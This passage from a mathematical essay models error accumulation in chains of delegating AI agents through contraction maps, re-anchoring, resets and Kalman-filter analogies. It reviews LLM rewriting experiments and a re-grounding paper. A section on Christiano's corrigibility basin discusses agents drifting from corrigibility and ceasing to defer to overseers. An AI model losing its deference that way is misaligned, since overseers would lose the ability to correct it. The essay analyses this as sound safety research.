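$$|z - x^*| \le |T(z) - T(x^*)| + |T(x^*) - x^*| \le c\,|z-x^*| + d,$$

so the fixed point lies within $d/(1-c)$ of the source. For $d = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, that is up to 5. In the laptop example, $d$ is 8 dollars and the chain does end the full 40 dollars away. The same kind of argument gives a minimum distance of $d/(1+c)$, so a chain settles exactly at the source only if a restatement leaves the source unchanged. A tester who saw 92 where the manager meant 100 might well accept the error, which is a fifth of what it becomes.

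Birken describes a related problem in numerical work, where programs usually stop iterating once two successive values are close together. A disturbed process can meet that test while it is still far from the true solution. Agreement between successive layers has the same weakness. At layer 30 of the example chain, the premium in the brief differs from the one in the previous brief by about a cent but is still 40 dollars too low.

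Re-anchoring changes the rule itself, because the source becomes one of its inputs. If each layer restates its brief and then moves the result a fraction $\lambda$ of the way back to the source, the rule is

$$(1-\lambda)\,T(x) + \lambda x^*.$$

Its contraction factor is $(1-\lambda)c$, and it moves the source by $(1-\lambda)d$. Putting these into the bound gives a distance of at most

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,d}{1-(1-\lambda)\,c}.$$

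For $d = 1$, $c = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit falls from 5 to 0.83. In the example, the premium settles at 93.3 dollars instead of 60. If the layer consults the source before restating, nothing corrects the restatement's error, and the limit is $d/(1-(1-\lambda)c)$. The table compares the two orders for $d = 1$ and $c = 0.8$.

| Pull strength $\lambda$ | Source consulted after restating | Source consulted before restating |
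|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As with random error, correcting after the restatement leaves less error than correcting before it. The zero in the last row again assumes a faultless check. A pull also helps when restatement does not contract. With $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the fixed point lies within $d$ of the source, whereas without the pull the error could grow by $d$ at every layer.

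Numerical analysts already use a similar rule. In Halpern iteration, which Gokavarapu and colleagues include among their schemes, each step mixes a fixed anchor with the result of $T$. Analysts normally let the weight on the anchor fade because they want to end at a fixed point of $T$. In a delegation chain, ending there would be the failure. If $T$ contracts and the pull toward the anchor fades with depth, the error stays bounded, but the chain drifts to where it would have settled without any pull.

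### Models that rewrite each other's text

Nobody can derive $c$ from a language model's design, so the evidence comes from experiments in which models process text repeatedly. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains in which each model received only the previous model's text and a fixed instruction. They used six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and three instructions: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The 20 starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. The researchers ran each combination five times for 50 steps and scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

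Their analysis resembles the linear contraction. For each property, they fitted a straight line to predict the score at step 50 from the score of the original text. If the slope $s$ is between $-1$ and 1, texts with different scores have moved closer together, and the line has a fixed point, which they call an attractor of strength $1-s$. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. A slope of 0.5 over 50 steps would mean a contraction factor of about 0.986 per step, if every step shrank differences equally. At that factor $1/(1-c)$ is about 73, so a shift too small to notice in one rewrite could add up to a large one if repeated at every step.

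Attraction was weakest for rephrasing, the task closest to delegation. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for continuing a text than for rephrasing (95% credible interval). Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and fell quickly to almost zero. The end points differed between models. Texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the final length depended more on the model than on the original text.

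A chain can keep the gist of a text and still change what it says. One starting text was an angry message that began by denying that the recipient was a friend. After 50 continuations by GPT-3.5, it had become a eulogy for a dear friend. After 50 rephrasings, each with an instruction to preserve the meaning, most of the complaints were still there, but the writer was now politely ending a friendship that the original said did not exist.

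The straight-line fit can yield only one attractor per condition, but for the two Llama models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values. A single contraction would have brought all those chains to the same place. The finding that different starting texts converge is still informative because it comes from comparing many starts.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, had a small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, rewrite a single starting sentence 50 times under one of two instructions. The sentence was "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." Tacheny measured similarity in meaning with a score calibrated to human judgments, where 1 means identical. When told to make the sentence slightly more fluent and preserve its meaning exactly, the model produced versions that each scored 0.82 to 0.95 against the one before,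 and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. When told to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, the model produced text that never settled, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the first regime contractive and the second exploratory.

As Tacheny acknowledges, "contractive" describes the loop's observed behavior, not a proven property. The observation also falls short of establishing a contraction, because the experiment used only one starting sentence and so had no second sequence with which to test whether distances shrink. The experiment does show that the instruction can determine whether a loop settles, at least for one model and one sentence.

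The fluent rewrites also show that a chain can be stable without being faithful. By step 50, the sentence described music as connecting people across "cultures and time zones". It had lost "generations" and gained a shared emotional experience that wasn't in the original. The similarity score barely reflects these changes. In Tacheny's calibration, 95% of the sentence pairs that people judge very similar score above 0.65, and 0.75 is well above that. If "generations" had been the manager's approval clause, the chain would have dropped it and still looked stable.

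### Correction that works only near the source

So far $T$ has contracted everywhere. If a layer corrects small errors but mistakes a large one for a deliberate change of plan, it contracts only near the source. Gokavarapu and colleagues make the related point that their constants hold only on a chosen region and can get worse as the region grows.

Suppose a layer contracts with factor $c$ for all objectives within a distance $R$ of a fixed point at the source. If no disturbance exceeds $(1-c)R$, the chain never leaves this region, because even at the edge the next error is at most $cR + (1-c)R = R$. For $c = 0.8$ and $R = 50$ dollars, misreadings of up to 10 dollars cannot push the chain out. But if larger misreadings are possible, however rare, a long enough chain will leave the region. It may then have nothing to bring it back, or it may settle at another attractor, such as the model's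 own default, and again look stable.

A condition that rules this out is the Foster–Lyapunov drift condition, which takes its name from the statistician F. G. Foster and the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. One version asks for constants $\gamma < 1$ and $K$ such that, whatever the current error,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e_{k+1}^2 \mid e_k\right] \le \gamma\,e_k^2 + K.$$

The left side is the average squared error at the next layer, given the error at this one. The squared error must shrink on average when $e_k$ is large, because $K$ is then relatively small, but when $e_k$ is small, $K$ allows the layer to make no correction. Applying the inequality repeatedly from $e_0 = 0$ shows that the average squared error is at most $K/(1-\gamma)$ at every depth. For the linear pull, $\gamma = (1-\lambda)^2$ and $K = \sigma^2$, so this bound equals the stationary variance.

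So the condition lets small errors persist but requires large ones to shrink. Suppose a layer ignores any error up to 20 dollars, but halves anything larger and then adds 10 dollars of noise. It satisfies the condition with $\gamma = 0.25$ and $K = 400$, so the typical error (the root of the average square) never exceeds about 23 dollars. A layer that corrects a 5-dollar error but accepts an 80-dollar error as a change of plan fails the condition, even if it looks more careful in everyday use.

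### How long a chain stays near the source

A chain that fails the condition can still be safe for a long time. Suppose the pull is linear up to a distance $R$ and the noise is normally distributed. Before it escapes, the error has roughly its stationary distribution, with variance $V$. In a normal distribution the density at distance $R$ is lower than at the centre by a factor of $\exp(-R^2/2V)$, so the chain visits the edge about that rarely. The expected time to escape therefore grows roughly as

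$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R^2}{2V}\right).$$

With a pull of 0.1 and 10 dollars of noise per layer, $V$ is about 526. The exponential is about 11 for $R = 50$ dollars and about 13,000 for $R = 100$. The full expression multiplies the exponential by a factor that depends on the pull and varies much more slowly, so these figures show how fast the time grows, not the number of layers. Halving the noise changes the exponent as much as doubling $R$. For a weak pull the exponent is close to $\lambda R^2/\sigma^2$, so doubling the pull doubles the exponent and roughly squares the exponential.

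If these assumptions held, a chain of three or five layers would almost never escape from a region of reasonable size, especially since it starts at the source. The doubtful assumption is that the noise is normal. If the recipient completely misreads the brief in one handoff out of 200, the expected time to escape is at most about 200 layers, however wide the region and however precise the other handoffs. A company that runs a thousand five-layer chains would see about 25 such misreadings.

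Perez and colleagues observed jumps of this kind. One chain of Mistral-7B, continuing a text about making Chinese chess more accessible, went from 12 hashtags at one step to 283 at the next, and by step 45 the text consisted of hashtags with short descriptions. By step 49 the text was shorter again, so a monitor that tracked only length could have reported a recovery even though the hashtags remained.

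### The basin of attraction around corrigibility

A fixed point's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a process returns to it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this idea in his essay *Corrigibility*. An agent is corrigible, roughly, if it helps its overseers to correct it. The core of his argument, quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, is that agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences, so if one agent inherits a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if it understands them imperfectly, because it knows the overseer would want that understanding improved. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so developers only need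 to get reasonably close to it.

In these terms, the ordinary agent has $\lambda = 0$ and passes on all of its error. The corrigible agent has a positive $\lambda$ because it treats the overseer's wishes as the original objective and its own understanding of them as possibly wrong. If this is right, even a poor approximation improves from one agent to the next.

Each agent also has to pass on the pull itself. A slightly less corrigible agent might build a successor that is less corrigible again, and the pull could fade to nothing. Christiano's argument covers small losses, since an agent that still defers to its overseer knows that the overseer would want the deference restored, but an agent that has stopped deferring doesn't have this reason to restore it. Participants in the debate have compared this to reprogramming a space probe by radio. Engineers can change almost anything about the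 probe, including the language in which it accepts commands, but if they upload code that breaks the receiver, no later command gets through.

Some critics doubt that the fixed point is stable. One imagines an agent that resolves always to help its overseer, except in the unlikely case that the overseer tries to hurt a friend. The agent is no longer corrigible, even though the exception seems harmless. The critic admitted that this story was made up and added that the original argument seemed to rest on a made-up story too. Others point out that an agent can drift in many directions and that the basin needs a restoring force in each of them. One reply is that a single argument could cover all the directions if the same reason for correction applies in each.

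Jeremy Gillen's December 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects to the picture itself. He describes the basin as an abstract way to talk about engineers who test a design, find problems, understand them and fix them. Corrigibility matters because an agent without it generally has an incentive to interfere with that work. On this description, much of the restoring force comes from the engineers, so it is limited by their ability to find and understand what is wrong. Another criticism is that an agent corrects itself towards whatever target its training gave it. This is again the problem of the distance between $z$ and $x^*$, and a broad basin around the wrong fixed point makes it worse.

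Neither side has measured anything that corresponds to $R$, $V$ or $\lambda$ for an agent's dispositions, and the escape time is so sensitive to them that intuitions about whether the basin is "broad" do little to resolve the disagreement. Delegation chains have one practical advantage, which is that the software running them can attach the manager's request to every brief, even if the layer writing the brief would have left it out. In Christiano's argument, the pull has to survive inside each agent.

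## Layers that amplify error and corrections that come at intervals

A layer can also enlarge the error it inherits. Suppose the sourcing agent works with a premium 12 dollars too low, so it drops a reliable but expensive brand from its comparison. The ordering agent sees only cheap models, infers that the manager cares even less about reliability, and works with a premium 14.40 dollars too low. It has multiplied the error by 1.2 before making any mistake of its own. If every layer does this, one wrong assumption leads to others, and a weak pull toward the source no longer bounds the error.

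Write $a$ for the factor by which a layer multiplies inherited error when nothing corrects it. With a pull of strength $\lambda$, the rule becomes

$$e_{k+1} = a(1-\lambda)\,e_k + w_k.$$

### The minimum pull

For $\lambda$ up to 1, inherited error shrinks only if $a(1-\lambda)$ is below 1, which means

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a}.$$

The minimum is 0.17 for $a = 1.2$, 0.33 for $a = 1.5$ and 0.5 for $a = 2$. Above it, the variance approaches $\sigma^2/[1-a^2(1-\lambda)^2]$. (The value 1.2, used throughout this section, is an illustration and not a measurement.)

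When layers amplify error, part of the pull is used up cancelling the amplification. At $a = 1.2$, a pull of 0.25 leaves a multiplier of 0.9, so the chain behaves like one with no amplification and a pull of 0.1. Its standard deviation settles at 2.29 times one layer's noise. A constant lean of 5 dollars per layer settles at an offset of 50 dollars, compared with 20 dollars for the same pull without amplification. A pull of 0.1 leaves a multiplier of 1.08, so the error grows without limit.

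Amplification makes little difference over a few layers. With no pull toward the original objective, amplification of 1.2 raises the standard deviation from 1.73 to 2.12 at layer 3, from 3.2 to 9.2 at layer 10, and from 4.5 to 58 at layer 20.

### Resets at fixed intervals

Comparing every brief with the source costs time and computation, so a designer may prefer a full correction every few layers. A *reset* removes the whole of the inherited error at one layer, which then adds only its own misreading. Counting the resetting layer as the first, the variance after $n$ layers is

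$$\sigma^2\left[1 + a^2 + \dots + a^{2(n-1)}\right] = \sigma^2\,\frac{a^{2n}-1}{a^2-1}.$$

If a reset comes every $m$ layers, the variance peaks at $n = m$, just before the next reset. For $\sigma = 1$, $a = 1.2$ and $m = 5$, the peak is 11.8, compared with 5 without amplification. The variance stays bounded however large $a$ is, because each error grows for at most $m$ layers.

If the size of each misreading is bounded, a fixed schedule also bounds the worst-case error. With misreadings of at most 10 dollars and the same $a$ and $m$, no layer is off by more than about 74 dollars.

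Longer intervals quickly increase the peak error, though. Going from 5 layers between resets to 10 doubles the peak variance in a chain without amplification, but multiplies it by 7 at $a = 1.2$. To keep the standard deviation within twice one layer's noise, the chain without amplification needs a reset every 4 layers and the amplifying chain every 2.

### Resets at random

Now suppose that nobody keeps count and each layer resets with probability $p$, independently of the others. (In this section $p$ is not the share of chains that have lost a requirement.) An agent that only sometimes decides to reread the original request behaves roughly like this. The inherited squared error is zero with probability $p$ and otherwise grows by $a^2$, so the variance $v_k$ follows

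$$v_{k+1} = (1-p)\,a^2\,v_k + \sigma^2.$$

It has a finite limit, $\sigma^2/[1-(1-p)a^2]$, only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

For $a = 1.2$ the threshold is 0.31, so random resets at one layer in five on average don't bound the variance, but a reset at exactly every fifth layer keeps it at or below 11.8. The table gives the peak variance for fixed resets and the limiting variance for random ones, both with $\sigma = 1$.

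| Average layers per reset | $a = 1$, either schedule | $a = 1.2$, fixed | $a = 1.2$, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.8 | no limit |
| 10 | 10 | 84.9 | no limit |

Long gaps between resets keep the average variance from converging, because variance grows faster with the length of a gap than the probability of the gap falls. With $p = 0.2$, about one chain in 87 passes through its first 20 layers without a reset, and the variance in such a chain is about 3,300. A 40-layer gap is 87 times less likely than a 20-layer gap, but the variance after it is about 1,500 times larger.

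A designer can avoid this with little overhead by letting agents choose when to reset but forcing a reset after a maximum number of layers. That maximum then bounds the error, as it does for a fixed schedule.

The threshold also appears in control engineering. A Kalman filter estimates the state of a changing system, such as the position of a vehicle, from noisy measurements. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) studied a filter whose measurements travel over an unreliable wireless network and arrive only with some probability. Between arrivals, an unstable system amplifies the error in the estimate. They proved that the expected squared error can grow without limit if the arrival probability is below a critical value. For a single quantity that grows by a factor $a$ per step, this value is $1 - 1/a^2$. In their example, $a$ has a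 magnitude of 1.25, so the critical probability is 0.36. In one simulation, raising the arrival probability slightly, from below the threshold to above it, reduced the estimation error roughly a thousandfold.

The measurements are noisy, so each one that arrives removes only part of the error, but the threshold is the same as for perfect resets. By the same reasoning, if an agent slightly misreads the original request when it resets, the limit on the error rises but the required reset frequency doesn't, provided the misreading doesn't grow with the error being corrected.

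Corrections that remove only a fraction of the error do need to come more often. If a correction of strength $\lambda$ arrives with probability $p$, the squared error is multiplied on average by $a^2[1-p+p(1-\lambda)^2]$, which is below 1 when

$$p\left[1-(1-\lambda)^2\right] > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

Sinopoli and colleagues give the equivalent condition for a filter that always applies the same correction. At $a = 1.2$, corrections that halve the error must reach at least 41% of layers. If every layer is corrected ($p = 1$), the condition reduces to the minimum constant pull of 0.17.

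Errors in different parts of an objective may also grow at different rates. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, show that when a system with several components is observed at irregular times, the critical probability of losing an observation is $1/a^2$, where $a$ is the growth factor of the fastest-growing component. In a delegation chain, the part of the request whose errors grow fastest would likewise determine how often corrections can be missed before error grows without bound, even if that part is small.

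The assumption that resets are independent of each other and of the error seems doubtful for agents. An agent that has drifted far from the request may be less likely to reread it, because the request no longer looks relevant to its current task. Resets would then be least frequent when the error is largest. A check triggered by suspicious plans would instead make resets more frequent when the error is large.

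### Typical errors and average errors

Even at $p = 0.2$, where the limit doesn't exist, about half of all layers in a long chain are either resetting layers or one or two layers after a reset. In those layers, the standard deviation is at most 2.1 times one layer's noise. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in a later paper with the same main title, proved for Kalman filters that the distribution of the error variance settles at any arrival probability above zero, under standard conditions on the system. Below the critical probability, the settled distribution has no finite mean.

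The threshold also depends on which average is used, a point that *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) makes about the expected size of the error and its expected square. For random resets, the average size stays finite if $(1-p)a < 1$, which at $a = 1.2$ requires $p$ above 0.17 instead of 0.31. So if each layer has a 20% chance of a reset, the average absolute error is finite but the variance is not. No $p$ below 1 limits the worst-case error, because a long enough chain will contain a gap of any length between resets.

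The right threshold depends on how the loss grows with the error. If the loss from a misjudged premium grows in proportion to the misjudgment, the manager can accept $p = 0.2$. If one huge error costs more than many small ones of the same total size, the threshold for the mean square is the better guide.

### Layers of mixed quality

The layers of a real chain may also differ in quality. Suppose each layer multiplies the error it inherits by a random factor $A$, which is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2.

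In the long run, the halvings outnumber the doublings. The average of $\log_2 A$ is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 1 = -0.6$, so an old error typically shrinks by a factor of $2^{-0.6}$, or 0.66, per layer. The average of $A$ itself is 0.8. But the average of the square is

$$\mathbb{E}[A^2] = 0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.$$

The variance therefore grows by $\sigma^2$ at every layer, exactly as in the random walk, and has no limit.

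Yet this chain is very different from a random walk, because its distribution does settle. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman describe a general way to see this, which is to read the chain backwards from the latest layer:

$$e_k = w_{k-1} + A_{k-1}w_{k-2} + A_{k-1}A_{k-2}w_{k-3} + \dots$$

A misreading from $n$ layers back is multiplied by $n$ factors, whose product is typically about $0.66^n$, or about 1/64 for ten layers. Because the effect of old misreadings fades, the total error has a limiting distribution, even though its variance has no finite limit. The average absolute error is at most five times the average size of a misreading.

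The infinite variance comes from rare runs of bad layers. Five doublings in a row have a probability of one in 3,125 and multiply an error by 32. A theorem by Harry Kesten, later extended by Charles Goldie, gives the frequency of such large errors. As Buraczewski and Damek (2016) state it in *A simple proof of heavy tail estimates for affine type Lipschitz recursions*, a unique settled distribution exists if the average logarithm of $A$ is negative and extreme new errors are rare enough. If $\mathbb{E}[A^\alpha] = 1$ also holds for some positive $\alpha$, then under some technical conditions the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls like $x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$. Here $\alpha = 2$, so errors larger than $2x$ are about a quarter as frequent as errors larger than $x$. Under a normal distribution, by comparison, errors beyond 6 standard deviations are more than a million times rarer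 than errors beyond 3.

One of the technical conditions fails in this example, because the logarithms of 0.5 and 2 lie on an evenly spaced grid. *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (2016) extends the theory to such cases. The tail still follows the power law overall, but with irregularities that persist.

Random resets are a special case in which the factor is 0 with probability $p$ and $a$ otherwise. For $p = 0.2$ and $a = 1.2$, the exponent is 1.22, so an error twice as large is still 43% as frequent.

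A tester would have trouble noticing any of this, because the variance in a sample of chains is always finite. A chain could well appear to keep errors small over a few hundred trials, and the next few hundred could contain one error large enough to double the estimated variance.

Removing bad layers from such a chain helps more than improving good ones. When 20% of layers double the inherited error, the variance grows without limit, but halving their frequency to 10% limits it to $2.7\sigma^2$. If the bad layers stayed at 20% and the good ones removed all of the inherited error instead of half, the variance would still be $5\sigma^2$.

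Limiting amplification doesn't prevent all large errors, because a single misreading can also be large. If single misreadings follow a power law, the accumulated error can follow one with the same exponent even when every layer in the chain corrects, according to results that *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015) attributes to Grincevičius and Grey.

### How much a correction has to convey

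A reset as described so far delivers the whole source objective. Many corrections convey much less, for instance a reviewer's yes or no. The data-rate theorem of control theory gives the minimum for a chain that amplifies error. A correction channel has to carry more than

$$\log_2 a$$

bits per layer. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, credit Tatikonda and Mitter with an influential version for disturbances of limited size, and Nair and Evans with one for disturbances that can be arbitrarily large.

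Suppose a layer's premium could lie anywhere in a range 40 dollars wide. One layer of amplification stretches the range by a factor of $a$. A message of $R$ bits can distinguish $2^R$ cases, so it can narrow the range by at most a factor of $2^R$. The range shrinks overall only if $2^R > a$.

For $a = 1.2$ the minimum is 0.26 bits per layer, less than one yes-or-no answer every three layers. Over three layers, the 40-dollar range grows to 69 dollars, and an answer to "is it above the midpoint?" cuts it to 35. With an answer only every fourth layer, the range grows to 83 dollars and the answer cuts it to 41.5, so it keeps widening. New misreadings add to the range, and a working scheme has to allow for them. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that this is possible, and that $\lfloor a \rfloor + 1$ distinct messages per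 step are necessary and sufficient, where $\lfloor a \rfloor$ is $a$ rounded down. One yes-or-no answer per layer is therefore enough for any $a$ that is at least 1 and less than 2.

The theorem hardly constrains a layer that can read the original request, since even a short email contains hundreds of bits, but it matters more for approval steps. A reviewer who approves 99% of plans conveys at most 0.08 bits per decision, which is too little to stabilise a chain with $a = 1.2$ even if the reviewer checks every layer. The sender of a correction must also know the layer's current state, and both sides must agree on what each message means, which they may not if the message is "Rejected" with no reason attached.

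If the amount of information varies at random from layer to layer, its average alone doesn't determine whether error stays bounded. Minero and colleagues derive the condition for that case. When a message of $R$ bits arrives with probability $p$ and nothing arrives otherwise, their condition has the same form as the one for partial corrections, with $2^{-R}$ in place of $1-\lambda$. One bit then has the same effect as a pull of 0.5. As $R$ grows, the condition approaches $p > 1 - 1/a^2$, the threshold for random resets, so if corrections come too rarely, no amount of information per message can keep error bounded.

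The theorem assumes that the receiver understands every message. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* covers channels that can garble messages, and shows that if any message can be mistaken for any other, as is typical of noisy channels, the error in an amplifying system has at best a power-law tail. Language models can misread corrections too. If a chain amplifies errors and each correction has even a small chance of being misread, rare large errors may be unavoidable however good the scheme is.

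All these results concern linear systems, but a layer that corrects only small errors is nonlinear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that, for nonlinear systems, bringing the system back to a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting state are different problems.

### The advice to re-ground every nine steps

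*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that make a series of calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. It reports as a key finding that re-grounding (checking against an authoritative source) about every 9 steps is enough to control error.

Their model gives each step $t$ a distortion $\Delta_t$ between 0 and 1, which compares the agent's response with the facts it should contain, and adds these up:

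$$D(T) = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T.$$

They assume that one response's influence on later distortions decays geometrically, with a factor $\beta$ below 1 in a simple chain. They also assume that re-grounding every $m$ steps removes all influence beyond $m$ steps. From the decay assumption, they prove that $D(T)$ stays within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ of its expected value, with high probability. The proof tracks the best forecast of $D(T)$, updated after each response. This forecast is a *martingale*, a process whose next value equals its present value on average, because new information can't move the best forecast in a predictable direction. Since no single response can change the forecast by more than a fixed amount, a standard inequality limits how far $D(T)$ is likely to stray from its expected value.

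The assumption of decay excludes amplification, and the resulting bound is very loose. With $\beta = 0.7$ and the paper's other constants, the 95% limit on the deviation is about 34 for 10 steps and 82 for 60, even though the sums cannot exceed 10 and 60. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues use narrower envelopes calibrated to the decay rate.

The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on cached data. The average sum was between 4.9 and 5.3 after 10 calls, and between 30 and 32 after 60 calls at $\beta = 0.7$, or about 0.5 per step in both cases. The paper concludes that distortion grows linearly and that exponential failure is ruled out.

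But a sum of numbers between 0 and 1 can't grow faster than linearly, whatever the agent does. It grows by 0.5 per step if the error at each step stays at 0.5. If errors compounded, later steps would have more distortion than earlier ones, and the curve would steepen toward its maximum slope of 1 per step. The straight line is therefore mild evidence against compounding in these tasks. It doesn't show whether the agent drifted from an original objective, because the metric compares each response with its own reference answer.

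The level of 0.5 also depends on the metric, which gave equal weight to matching facts and to overall similarity in meaning. For Mistral-7B over 30 steps, fact matching alone gave 0.90 per step and similarity alone gave 0.17. The facts were noun phrases, so a correct answer in different words could score badly. The reported 80% reduction in distortion from "semantic weighting" comes from changing the metric's weights, not the agents.

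The interval of 9 comes from asking when the influence of a response falls below 5%:

$$\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.7} \approx 8.4,$$

which rounds up to 9. Fan and colleagues chose the 0.7 themselves. It is the probability with which their query generator builds the next query on the previous ones. They later estimated decay rates of 0.68 to 0.71 from correlations between distortions, which agrees with the setting but doesn't show how fast errors fade in agents that write their own queries. For $\beta = 0.9$ the same formula gives 29 steps, so it recommends less frequent checks when errors last longer.

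This is because the formula gives the time an error takes to fade without a reset. If each step keeps 70% of the inherited error and adds independent noise, the variance reaches 99.8% of its limit by step 9. A reset every 9 steps would barely lower the peak variance and would lower the average over the cycle by about 11%.

None of the paper's experiments, including those in the appendices, compares agents with and without re-grounding. The appendices report further tests with a third model, longer chains, stronger dependence and corrupted tool outputs. They also derive the 9 from the formula. This derivation shows that the recommendation follows from the assumptions, which already include perfect re-grounding.

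The formula is meaningless for a chain that amplifies error, because errors don't fade. The interval between resets has to be set from $a$, which a tester could estimate by giving a layer briefs with errors of known size and measuring the errors it passes on. At $a = 1.2$ with a reset every 9 layers, the standard deviation of the error would reach 7.6 times that of one layer's noise. If each layer adds 10 dollars of noise, the typical error would reach 76 dollars on a 100-dollar premium.

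## Misread and incomplete requests

The analysis so far assumes that a layer consulting the source reads it correctly, apart from the random error it would make anyway. But a manager's message can be harder to interpret than a brief from the layer above, which at least concerns the task at hand. The more a layer relies on the message, the more its misreading of the message affects its work, so a stronger pull toward the source can increase the error.

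### The best pull when reading is noisy

Suppose layer $k+1$ reads the source objective as $x^* + v_k$. The reading error $v_k$ averages zero, has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of all other errors. The delegation error then follows

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)\,e_k + \lambda v_k + w_k.$$

Each layer now adds noise with variance $\sigma^2 + \lambda^2\tau^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$, so the variance approaches

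$$\frac{\sigma^2+\lambda^2\tau^2}{\lambda(2-\lambda)}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$\tau^2\lambda^2 + \sigma^2\lambda - \sigma^2 = 0.$$

The positive root is the best pull, and the variance there is $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The table gives the limiting variance for $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Pull strength $\lambda$ | $\tau^2 = 0$ | $\tau^2 = 1$ | $\tau^2 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
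| 0.1 | 5.26 | 5.32 | 5.47 |
| 0.25 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.83 | 2.56 |
| 0.62 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

For $\tau^2 = 4$, the best pull is 0.39, which gives a variance of 2.56, compared with 5 for a layer that relies entirely on its own reading. In the laptop example, with 10 dollars of interpretation noise and 20 dollars of reading noise, the typical error is 16 dollars at the best pull and 22 dollars at full reliance. Any pull between 0.25 and 0.6 keeps the variance within 14% of the minimum, so the exact value matters little.

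The chain's final variance is lower than that of a single reading, which is 4. Each layer keeps part of what earlier layers concluded, so the chain in effect averages several independent readings. When reading is very noisy, the best pull is close to $\sigma/\tau$ and the variance is close to $\sigma\tau$.

The best pull is also the gain of a Kalman filter, the estimation method used above for intermittent measurements. The filter weights each new measurement by

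$$\frac{V}{V+\tau^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of its estimate before the measurement arrives. Here that is $2.56/6.56 = 0.39$. In the usual application, the target moves and the estimate follows it. In a delegation chain, the target stays still and the layers' own errors move the estimate, but the difference between the two obeys the same equation.

A Kalman filter also adjusts its gain at each step. In a chain that starts without error, the best pull is 0.2 at layer 2, 0.31 at layer 3 and 0.36 at layer 4, because early briefs contain little error to correct. A designer can influence these values in a language model only through prompts and training, and would first have to measure $\sigma$ and $\tau$.

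### A misreading that every layer shares

Averaging works only if the layers misread the request in different ways. Suppose instead that every layer misreads it by the same amount $m$:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)\,e_k + \lambda m + w_k.$$

The average error settles at $m$ for any pull between 0 and 2, so the chain becomes consistent but wrong, as it did when every layer took "within reason" to mean 60 dollars. A stronger pull reduces the offset caused by a constant lean, but it doesn't change $m$.

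A partly shared misreading is a mixture of the two cases. If half of the reading variance of 4 is common to all layers, the best pull rises to 0.5 and the total variance to 4. If all of it is common, the best pull is 1 and the total variance is 5. As the shared portion grows, the formula gives a stronger pull toward the original objective, but re-anchoring helps less.

A weak pull offers some protection only if the chain starts at the true objective, because the error then approaches $m$ slowly. A real first layer works only from the request, so its error starts near $m$. Using different models at different layers could help more, if they misread the request differently.

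### The request and the objective behind it

A layer that understood every word would still recover only what the manager wrote. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified if the query and the available context together don't determine which actions the user wants. The same message can therefore be complete for one agent but not for another. An agent that handled the manager's last three orders may know what "within reason" means, while a new subagent with the same message doesn't.

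Leaving information out of a request doesn't always do harm. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from test tasks, groups the altered tasks by how agents perform on them. Some removals cause consistent failure, some make the outcome vary, and some have no effect because agents infer what is missing.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from queries to three deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. Removing the scope, technical terms and user's preferences together lowered the answers' scores against the original need by 26 to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. But the share of citations that supported their claims, which they measured for two of the agents, did not change significantly. One query asked about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery,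 the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

The agents drew their search terms less from the user's query and, in most conditions, more from outside both the query and what they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents filled the gaps with habits learned in training. If so, a chain that uses one model throughout would probably fill a gap similarly at every layer, which is the case of a shared $m$. This is an inference, because Wen and colleagues tested single agents rather than chains.

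### Several requirements at once

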